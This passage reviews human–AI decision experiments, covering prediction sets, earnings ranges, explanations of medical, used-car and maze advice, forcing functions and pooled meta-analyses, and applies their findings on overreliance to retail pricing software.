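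Overall, people labeled 41% of the images correctly without a prediction, 63% with one guess, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. The differences between the displays were larger on the hard, distorted images, as the table shows.

| Hard distorted images | No prediction | Best guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
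| Sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, a set clearly helped the most. In the second, people with a set did no better than people with no prediction, and people with the best guess or the ten guesses did worse. The model's best guess was wrong on nearly all of these images. On easy distorted images, people did better with one guess (89.6%) than with a set (79.5%).

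The guarantee no longer held for the distorted images, because they differed too much from the old ones. The sets still contained the right label for 90% of the hard distorted images in the experiment, because they had grown so long. A pricing model's sets might not grow when the guarantee no longer holds. After a rival closes, for example, the model's inputs could look normal, and its sets would stay short.

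Long lists also leave people with a lot of work to do in choosing the right label. On ordinary images, when people shown a prediction set chose a wrong label, the right one was in the set 60% of the time. Participants said they would pay between $1.70 and $1.84 to use each display again, although each had raised their expected earnings by less than $1.

A retailer could list several permitted prices in the same way, but it could not calibrate the list, because it never learns which price would have been best. It can calibrate only predictions of outcomes it later sees, such as the number of coats sold at the price it charged.

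### What $180 to $240 means

When the prediction is a number, the same method gives a range. Suppose a model forecasts the auction prices of used bicycles. Its developers take 99 past sales that it did not train on and sort the forecast errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is $30, then a range of $30 either side of each new forecast will contain at least 90% of actual prices on average. A bicycle with a forecast of $210 gets a range of $180 to $240.

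When pricing software shows an analyst $210 with the same range, its meaning depends on what the software calculated.

| What the range contains | What an analyst can conclude about charging $225 |
|---|---|
| The likely sale price of one item, as at the auction | A sale at $225 would be no surprise |
| The middle 80% of past prices for similar items | Others have charged it, perhaps unprofitably |
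| Prices with a forecast profit close to the best | It should cost little, if the forecast is right |
| The likely position of the best price, given limited data | It might be better than $210, but $210 is the better guess |
| Limits that a manager has set | The company allows it |

Profit ranges are the most useful display for deciding whether to override a recommended price. Suppose a coat costs the retailer $110, and the model forecasts sales of 310 minus the price. At $210, the retailer sells 100 coats and makes $10,000. At $220, it sells 90 and makes $9,900, and at either $180 or $240 it makes $9,100. An analyst with a modest reason to prefer $220 risks only $100 by choosing it. The calculation depends on the model's demand forecast, so it would be wrong if the model had missed the rival's closure.

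A probability range also needs its percentage, because a 95% range and an 80% range can look identical on the screen. If actual prices follow a bell curve, the chance of a price above $230 is about 10% when $180 to $240 is a 95% range and about 20% when it is an 80% range.

The range doesn't show why it is wide. Buyers may differ in what they will pay, in which case nobody can narrow it much. Or the model may have had few sales to learn from, in which case an analyst who knows the product could add a lot of useful information. The range also doesn't show whether it is safer to price too high or too low. At the end of a season, an unsold coat may be worth almost nothing, so a price below the middle of the range could be the better choice.

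Analysts can usefully check whether their own price falls inside the range, but the check does not settle which price to charge. The model's data do not clearly contradict a price of $225, but an analyst who would charge $280 needs a specific reason to override the recommendation. The rival's closure could be one, because the range is based on sales from before the closure.

### Drivers who saw a range of earnings

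Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied how people use ranges in real work. They gave 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers in four American cities a tool that they could use on seven working days. It recommended when to work and estimated their earnings from past data. One group saw weekly and hourly average earnings, and another saw daily and hourly averages. Two other groups saw a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile around the average, one of them with more cautious wording about what a driver would earn "on average".

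Drivers who saw ranges with ordinary wording gave the tool an initial trust score of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for those who saw only weekly and hourly averages (*p* = 0.028). The difference was no longer significant after drivers had used the tool. Drivers who saw ranges with cautious wording had about the same initial trust as those who saw only averages. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible.

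Reliance followed a different pattern from trust. Ranges alone did not significantly change drivers' intention to keep using the tool the next day, but ranges with cautious wording increased it (*p* = 0.041), as did daily averages (*p* = 0.037). The groups were small, and the researchers counted drivers who did not complete the next day's survey as relying less, so some of the difference reflects dropout. The researchers did not measure whether the ranges led drivers to choose better hours.

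In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they liked them, and all three said they had paid somewhat more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. Two found the pessimistic figure hard to believe, even as an estimate of what some other driver might earn. The range described past earnings across many drivers, so it was also a poor guide for anyone who worked in an unusual way. One participant, who delivered by bicycle, felt it did not reflect how he worked.

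Pricing staff could be selective in a similar way. A salesperson who wants to close a deal might treat $180 as the recommended price, while an analyst with a margin target might aim for $240. Companies that show ranges could check for this by looking at where in the range each person's final prices fall and whether that depends on the item or the person.

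## Written reasons attached to wrong advice

A percentage or range shows how uncertain a recommendation is, while a written explanation usually gives reasons to accept it. A language model can write such reasons in seconds for any answer, including a wrong one. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affected 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, who were in the clinical years of their course and so had some training in the subject.

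### Fifteen prescription cases

Each student worked through 15 prescription cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. Each case had five options, one of them right. Students first divided 100 points among the options according to how likely each was to be right, then saw advice from ChatGPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right on about 73% of cases, while the students had scored 62% working alone on an earlier set of questions.

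For each answer, students could earn up to 2 yuan:

payment = 2 − Σ (p − x)²

Here *p* is the probability the student gave an option, *x* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and the sum covers all five options. Putting everything on the right option paid 2 yuan, putting everything on a wrong one paid nothing, and spreading the points evenly paid 1.2 yuan. Under this rule, people earn most on average by reporting what they believe. The hour-long session paid about $15, roughly five times the local minimum hourly wage. The apartment experiments had paid a flat fee.

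The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. The advice was either a single option or a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another, and came with or without an explanation. An explanation might list the symptoms and test results that pointed to the recommended answer. The table shows the average probability that students gave the right option after seeing the advice.

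| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Both differences were statistically significant. (The abstract of an earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives them as 4.3 and 4.6 points, but the draft's table has the same figures as the later version.) Explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall because the advice was usually right.

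A gain in average accuracy can leave a company no better off. In the earlier example of 100 recommended prices, 80 were right, rejecting a right price cost $100, and accepting a wrong one cost $500. If explanations had the same effects on a pricing analyst, they would prevent about five wrongful rejections, saving $504, and cause about one more wrongful acceptance, costing $490. If the model were right only 73% of the time, adding explanations would lose the company about $200 for every 100 prices.

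### Students who were right at first

The overall figures include many cases in which the student and the advice agreed from the start, so the effect is easier to see where they disagreed. The table again shows the probability placed on the right option. The earlier draft gives the figures from before the advice.

| | Before advice | After advice, no explanation | After advice, with explanation |
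|---|---|---|---|
| Student wrong at first, advice right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right at first, advice wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Without an explanation, students moved 66 points towards the right answer when the advice was right, and 44 points away from it when the advice was wrong. With an explanation, they moved 80 points towards it and 59 points away. The explanation added about 14 points in each direction, so the students followed the advice more closely (a lower threshold) but were no better at telling good advice from bad (unchanged discrimination).

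Khanna and colleagues grouped the students by how accurate and how certain they were before the advice. Explanations of wrong advice hurt the accurate but uncertain students most, cutting the probability they put on the right option by 12.4 points. Among the inaccurate but confident, explanations brought a net gain of 9.9 points. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a student who puts only 6% on the right answer can't lose 12 points.

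Two other medical studies found that explanations can make beginners less accurate, but only one found that they can also help beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. In a study of skin-condition diagnosis by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), language-model explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but experienced primary-care doctors benefited in both cases.

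Orson Xu, the lead author of the skin study, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the easiest to mislead. The better students in Wuhan were still students, and many of them gave up right answers that an experienced doctor might have kept, so the finding that they suffered most only seems to conflict with Xu's point. A pricing analyst in a first season with a product line is probably closer to the students than to the doctors.

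### How accurate the students took the advice to be

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how much weight the students gave the advice, compared with how much it deserved. They started from Bayes' rule. If the advice is right 73% of the time, and a wrong recommendation is equally likely to be any of the four other options, each of those has a 6.75% chance of being recommended. A student who gave the recommended option a probability of *p* beforehand should then give it

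π = 0.73p ÷ [0.73p + 0.0675(1 − p)]

A student who has no idea and gives each option 20% should end up giving the recommended option exactly 73%. One who already gave it 30% should end up at 82%.

The researchers ran this calculation backwards. From a student's probabilities before and after the advice, they worked out how accurate the advice would have to be to justify the change:

implied accuracy = π(1 − p) ÷ [π(1 − p) + 4p(1 − π)]

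A student who goes from 20% to 88% is treating the advice as 88% accurate. (The paper's own illustration, a student who goes from 30% to 85%, contains a slip. It gives the implied accuracy as about 85%, but the formula gives 77%.)

| Implied accuracy | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Advice wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Explanations increased students' overrating of the advice by 4.3 points when it was right and 3.4 points when it was wrong. When the advice was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate, though its true accuracy was 73%. This 15.2-point gap is the researchers' headline figure, but students without explanations already overrated the advice by 10.9 points in the same cases. When the advice was wrong, the gap was 6.2 points with explanations and 2.8 points without. Explanations therefore account for less than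 a third of the gap when the advice was right and just over half when it was wrong.

The estimated extra confidence in right advice is also hard to interpret as a mistake. A student who sees the recommended drug and remembers why it is correct has good reason to be more confident than Bayes' rule allows from the advice alone. Extra confidence in wrong advice is stronger evidence of overreliance, because it could only do harm.

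### Why a bad reason can persuade

Khanna and colleagues propose, to explain the results, that an explanation multiplies the odds a person gives to the recommended answer, by a factor that grows with how good the explanation sounds. Suppose a student gives option A 80% and option B 5%, and the AI wrongly recommends B. By Bayes' rule, the student should now give A 54% and B 36%, and so should still choose A. If a fluent explanation then doubles the odds of B, the student gives A 39% and B 53%, and changes the answer. The same explanation would have helped if B had been the right answer.

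The factor would do no harm if explanations of wrong answers sounded worse than explanations of right ones. The researchers assume they don't, because a language model writes its reasons to suit the answer it has reached and has no separate information about whether that answer is right. The results fit this assumption but don't prove it.

The quality of a reason is a better clue to whether advice is right when the advice comes from a person than when it comes from software. In a 2024 study of people explaining financial choices to one another, explanations helped true answers spread, mainly because people gave richer explanations for right answers. Someone who has guessed usually has less to say. A person who has learned from colleagues to trust detailed answers will go wrong with software that gives equally detailed reasons for right and wrong answers.

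*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other reasons why people accept weak explanations. Many readers judge an explanation by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise instead of working through it. Some trust a system more simply because it gives explanations, and readers who don't know the subject can't spot some errors. Developers also train language models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers, so the training may favor the qualities that make an explanation persuasive, whether or not the answer is right.

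### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then looked for features of an answer that would help people reject it when it was wrong. They first asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants grew suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself, and they looked for sources to check its claims.

The researchers followed this with an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Its answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

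People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. This result is less certain because the contradictions arose naturally in the model's answers, and those answers may have differed from the others in ways that also made people doubt them. A wrong answer can also come with a consistent explanation, which gives the reader no such warning.

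Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That saves time when the answer is right, but it also removes one way they might have found out that the answer was wrong.

Sources help only if they are real and people look at them. Kim and colleagues cite research that found that popular AI search engines often give inaccurate sources, and another study in which participants rarely clicked the links. The equivalent for a recommended price would be a link to the sales and stock records behind it, which the retailer controls and can check.

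### Doubt beside an argument

Khanna and colleagues expected students to be less easily misled when they saw probabilities next to the explanation, but the results for wrong advice surprised them.

| Probability on the right option, advice wrong | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities for several options | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when the advice came as probabilities and by 3.1 points, which was not significant, when it was a single option. The researchers conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But among students who saw explanations, those given probabilities still did better on wrong advice than those given a single option. The difference between 6.6 and 3.1 points is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

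A more cautious reading is that probabilities gave students some protection against wrong advice and the explanation removed part of it, or nearly all of it by the researchers' measure of implied accuracy. Without explanations, students gave wrong advice too much weight in 63.5% of cases when they saw probabilities and 75.8% when they saw a single option. With explanations, the figures were 76.2% and 77.0%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation of why the AI favored an answer led students to forget how uncertain the AI was.

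An explanation can also express doubt, for instance with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues report that recent studies of such phrases, and of highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, found that some forms helped people rely on the right answers and others didn't. The puzzle experiments showed that an expression of doubt helps only if it appears mainly with wrong recommendations, so a phrase like "this price may need review" doesn't help if it appears under every price.

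### Used-car prices and reasons without content

The experiment closest to pricing work is by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which matched the correct answers set by three independent experts for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw explanations of up to two sentences.

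| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations significantly increased how often participants followed right advice (*p* = 0.007). Participants also followed wrong advice slightly more often, but that change was not significant (*p* = 0.52). These results look more encouraging than those of the medical experiment, although the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts. By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity rose from 0.27 to 0.35 and the threshold fell from −0.39 to −0.49. These small changes would save the company only about $150 in the example of 100 prices.

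Participants were poor at the task with or without explanations. They overrode about 30% of the verdicts, and two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the best group was correct only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better on average by accepting every verdict.

Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two conclusions agreed, showing them raised the share of participants who followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share who overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Agreement did not make the AI's advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not. A price explanation that cites both slow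 sales and high stock could mislead people in the same way. These look like two independent reasons, but stock is often high because sales are slow.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to expose errors because they described how the AI reached its verdict and gave people no new evidence about the car. The researchers' instructions may also have contributed, because they told GPT-5.1 to leave any conflict between the photographs and the specifications out of its main explanation.

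The extreme case is a *placebic explanation*, which has the form of a reason but no content, such as "We recommend $59 because it is the best price for this item." Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study showing that placebic explanations can increase people's trust in a system. There was a hint of the same effect in the medical experiment, where students who were due to receive explanations expected to learn slightly more from the advice before they saw it. However, they knew what the explanations were like after the first case, and the difference was clear only for cases where the advice turned out to be right.

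Few vendors would write a sentence as uninformative as the one about $59, but longer explanations can be nearly as bad. A simple check is to attach the explanation to a different price and see whether anything in it becomes false. If nothing does, the explanation can't help an analyst tell a right price from a wrong one.

### Explanations that cite a clue

Evidence from a trivia tournament is more favorable to explanations that refer to something specific. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 games in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built by other participants. On some questions, a team gave its own answer first and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then chose a final answer.

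When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. One tournament question shows how a team can check this kind of explanation. It asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the team answered nitrogen. One AI teammate agreed. The other, with 93% confidence, reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon. Boron has atomic number 5 and fluorine has 9, so anyone who knows these numbers can see that the answer is nitrogen, which has 7. The team kept its answer.

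However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random. The agents wrote their own, and those that cited clues may also have been better at trivia, so teams may have switched for reasons other than the explanations. The 12% also applies only to teams that were wrong at first. A harder test is whether teams that are right at first can resist a wrong answer that cites a clue.

Written reasons may lead people to trust wrong advice. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question predicted whether an AI's answer was right, but players based their trust on other features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. A quotation can therefore win trust whether or not it supports the answer. When players and the AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by stated confidence gave results close to chance.

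As in the used-car experiment, agreement also misled people. When one of the two AI teammates agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Players' errors on these questions did fall from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But players soon found out the right answers in this game, which pricing analysts seldom do.

### A paragraph for every price

Suppose a retailer's software recommends cutting a jacket to $59 and writes:

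"Demand for this jacket has softened in a competitive market. A price of $59 will support sales while protecting your margin."

It could say the same about almost any jacket at almost any price. Now suppose it writes:

"Your shop sold 9 jackets last week, down from 21 the week before. It has 140 left and a target of 20 by 31 March. Only 14 jackets have ever sold below $65, so the forecast at $59 is uncertain."

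An analyst who knows that the shop closed for three days last week can see that the software has mistaken the closure for a fall in demand. The last sentence also gives a reason for the doubt, so an analyst who has sold similar jackets at $59 can judge whether it matters.

The second paragraph is also more persuasive, so it will do more harm if the analyst doesn't check it. The figures look authoritative even if the language model has copied them wrongly or left out the one that matters. To reduce copying errors, the software can insert the numbers directly from the sales records and link each one to its source, so that the model writes only the words around them. Omissions are harder to deal with, because nothing on the page shows that a fact is missing. The time checking takes also matters, because an analyst with four hundred items to review may not click any of the links.

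Changing the order in which the screen shows information may help. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they saw it first. Analysts could enter their own price, or at least a quick judgement of whether the current price is too high, before the software shows the recommendation and its reasons.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, which they estimate would be worth $2.59 billion a year to health care, against $1.82 billion for explaining everything. One version in the earlier draft explains advice only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. With the costs used here and the effects they measured, explaining a price pays only if it has about an 80% chance of being right:

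chance right × 6.3 points × $100 > chance wrong × 4.9 points × $500

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold falls to about 44%. The rule assumes that the confidence figures are well calibrated and that an explanation has the same effect at every level of confidence. Analysts would also soon notice that doubtful prices come without an explanation. Its absence could be a useful warning, but analysts could also stop checking the prices that have one.

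A retailer can test whether its software's written explanations help analysts without knowing the best price for every item. It could take a sample of items, give the software a wrong stock count or last month's cost for some of them, and have it write its usual explanations for the resulting prices. Half the analysts would see the prices with explanations and half without, and none of the prices would reach the shops. If the explanations help, analysts who see them should reject more of the faulty prices without rejecting more of the sound ones. The faults should include some that the explanations don't mention, since analysts can question a stock count much more easily when it appears on the screen.

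## When explanations help: maze experiments and pooled results

An analyst can question a stock count on the screen because checking it takes a few seconds. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends largely on how much effort checking takes. They suggest that people often accept wrong answers because checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task alone. They tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 online participants.

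### What it takes to make checking worthwhile

Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioral economics the idea that people weigh mental effort against what it earns them. On this account, a person checks a recommendation only if

chance that it is wrong × reward for a right answer > effort of the cheapest way to check it

The reward can be money, pride in the work, or avoiding a serious mistake. The researchers describe the account in words, and the inequality is a simplified version in which a check always leads to the right answer.

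Suppose a maze-solving program is wrong 20% of the time, and a right answer is worth 50 points to a participant. Checking the program's answer then gains 10 points on average, before subtracting effort. Solving a hard maze takes 15 points of effort, and solving an easy one takes 4. Following the program's explanation takes 2 points of effort if it is clear and 14 if it is confusing, and a participant who finds a mistake still has to solve the maze.

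| Maze and display | Gain from checking | Effort of the cheapest check | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no explanation | 10 | 15 (solve it) | Accepts unchecked |
| Hard, clear explanation | 10 | 5 (2 + 20% of 15) | Checks |
| Hard, confusing explanation | 10 | 15 (solve it) | Accepts unchecked |
| Hard, no explanation, double reward | 20 | 15 (solve it) | Checks |
| Easy, no explanation | 10 | 4 (solve it) | Checks |
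| Easy, clear explanation | 10 | 2.8 (2 + 20% of 4) | Checks |

As the researchers predicted, the clear explanation makes a difference on the hard maze but not on the easy one, which the participant would have checked anyway.

### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, about as often as people working alone in a pilot (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line. When the suggested exit was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could see the mistake.

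The first experiment, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The second added 170 people who read the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it drawn. In the third, 31 new people worked on the hardest mazes, with paths drawn to make mistakes more obvious. For 16 of them the path stopped when it hit a wall, and for the other 15 it turned blue after crossing one. In the fourth, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

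The table shows how much each change reduced the acceptance of wrong exits, with 95% intervals. An interval that includes zero means the experiment found no clear effect.

| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
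| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Path that stops at the wall instead of no explanation | Hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

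These estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentages. They appear to be changes in log-odds. If so, the 1.74 for hard mazes would mean that the odds of accepting a wrong exit fell by a factor of nearly six, for example from a probability of 50% to about 15%.

Written directions described the same path but worked no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty. In the fourth experiment, highlighting the path in blue reduced overreliance more than multiplying the pay by fifty did. None of the 15 people who saw the highlighted path accepted a wrong exit, but they made only about 45 decisions, so the true rate could still be several percent.

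The fifth experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. The 76 participants chose between doing a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and doing it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. Over five choices, the software adjusted the lower offer to find the amount at which a person would be equally happy with either. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the second difference was about 2 cents.

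The experiments support the predictions well, but they do not show that people made the calculation. The researchers did not measure effort directly, and participants could judge how often the AI was wrong only from their practice mazes. The result may also depend on the task. Before the maze experiments, the same researchers ran two registered experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages and stopped them early because they saw no large effect. They think the task was too easy, since many participants wrote that they had skimmed the text for the answer.

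Mazes also suit explanations unusually well because the highlighted path contains everything a person needs to catch an error, and the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Helena Vasconcelos says developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than doing the task.

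### Answers that are cheap to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the answer, which explanations of how a model reached its answer usually don't do. For example, a person can verify Einstein's birthplace from a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But highlighting the positive words in a film review doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may be scathing.

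Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the apartment experiments with a visible formula, they did not. The remaining three showed a gain, but people seemed to do as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. A fairer test would have had someone else classify them before seeing the results.

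Fok and Weld propose a variation on the maze that is closer to pricing. The maze has three exits, and the task is to find the one with the shortest route from the start. If the AI draws only the route to its chosen exit, people can see that the route is valid but not that it is the shortest. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but they did not test this.

Recommending $59 for a jacket likewise implies that $59 is better than the other permitted prices. A screen could show forecast profits at $55, $59 and $65, but the analyst still couldn't verify the choice the way anyone can compare the lengths of three lines on a maze, because the forecasts depend on a demand estimate that the analyst can't see. Later sales won't settle the question either, because they depend partly on chance.

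For the same reason, Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose two identical loan applicants get the same recommendation, and one repays while the other defaults. Under the usual definition, accepting one recommendation was appropriate and accepting the other was not, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right given what is known at the time. This definition suits pricing better, but a company can apply it only if it knows roughly how often its analysts and its software are right on different kinds of items.

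### Making it harder to accept without thinking

A company can also leave the explanation as it is and make it harder for people to accept a recommendation without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

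The forcing designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation only after the person clicked a button, chose an answer, or waited 30 seconds. Two simpler designs showed them immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
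| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance (*p* = 0.003), but people with no AI still did best on the meals where the AI was wrong. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people shown its suggestion at once were right on about 72% of meals, and people in the forcing designs on about 67%. The forcing designs therefore led people to reject more bad advice but also more good advice. At the error costs used earlier, this would save about $1,200 on 100 prices, 20 of them wrong.

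People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences were not significant. These ratings only weakly support the researchers' claim that people liked the most effective designs least. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

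The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more found both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For those who enjoy it less, the change from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved at finding just the ingredient.

The larger drawback for an analyst is probably the added time. A 30-second wait on each of four hundred items adds three hours and twenty minutes, so a retailer would have to reserve the wait for the prices most likely to be wrong.

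### More confident, but no more accurate

Explanations can also make people feel surer without making them right more often. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effects on confidence and accuracy by revealing the AI's help in stages. In their first study, 27 people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

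| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, though no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by only a fifth of a point (*p* = 0.010) and did not improve their accuracy. The sample was small, but a manager who asked these people whether the explanations had helped would have been misled.

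In a separate study, 80 people answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% of those who saw only the AI's answer. They followed the AI's right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). The explanations helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the people who saw them scored higher than the AI's 60%.

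This fits the idea of verifiability, since a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question. But explanations by human experts were much less useful (55.5%), and Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on similar questions. Each group in the newer study had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

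### Results from 106 experiments

Pooled results are useful because single experiments often disagree. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

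| | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, when the AI beat people alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The study's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reports tests that showed signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.64 is probably too high. The tests showed no such signs in the comparison with the stronger of the two.

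The last two rows of the table matter most for a retailer. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with earlier experiments that used the same screens and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI again with 73%, and the two together with 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A retailer would therefore do well to check whether its analysts know more than the software about a category before letting them override prices there.

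In the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. But the analysis measures overall performance, so better results when the advice is right can cancel worse results when it is wrong. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Their suggestion that researchers might give these features less attention therefore goes too far. The analysis does rule out a large benefit from adding just any explanation.

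Explanations may also be less effective with data in tables, which is mostly what a pricing screen shows. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues of 44 studies from nine papers found explanations more effective with text than with tables.

### Thirty trials in one session

A newer analysis of the same experiments suggests that their design limited people's performance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that the experiments typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the right answers.

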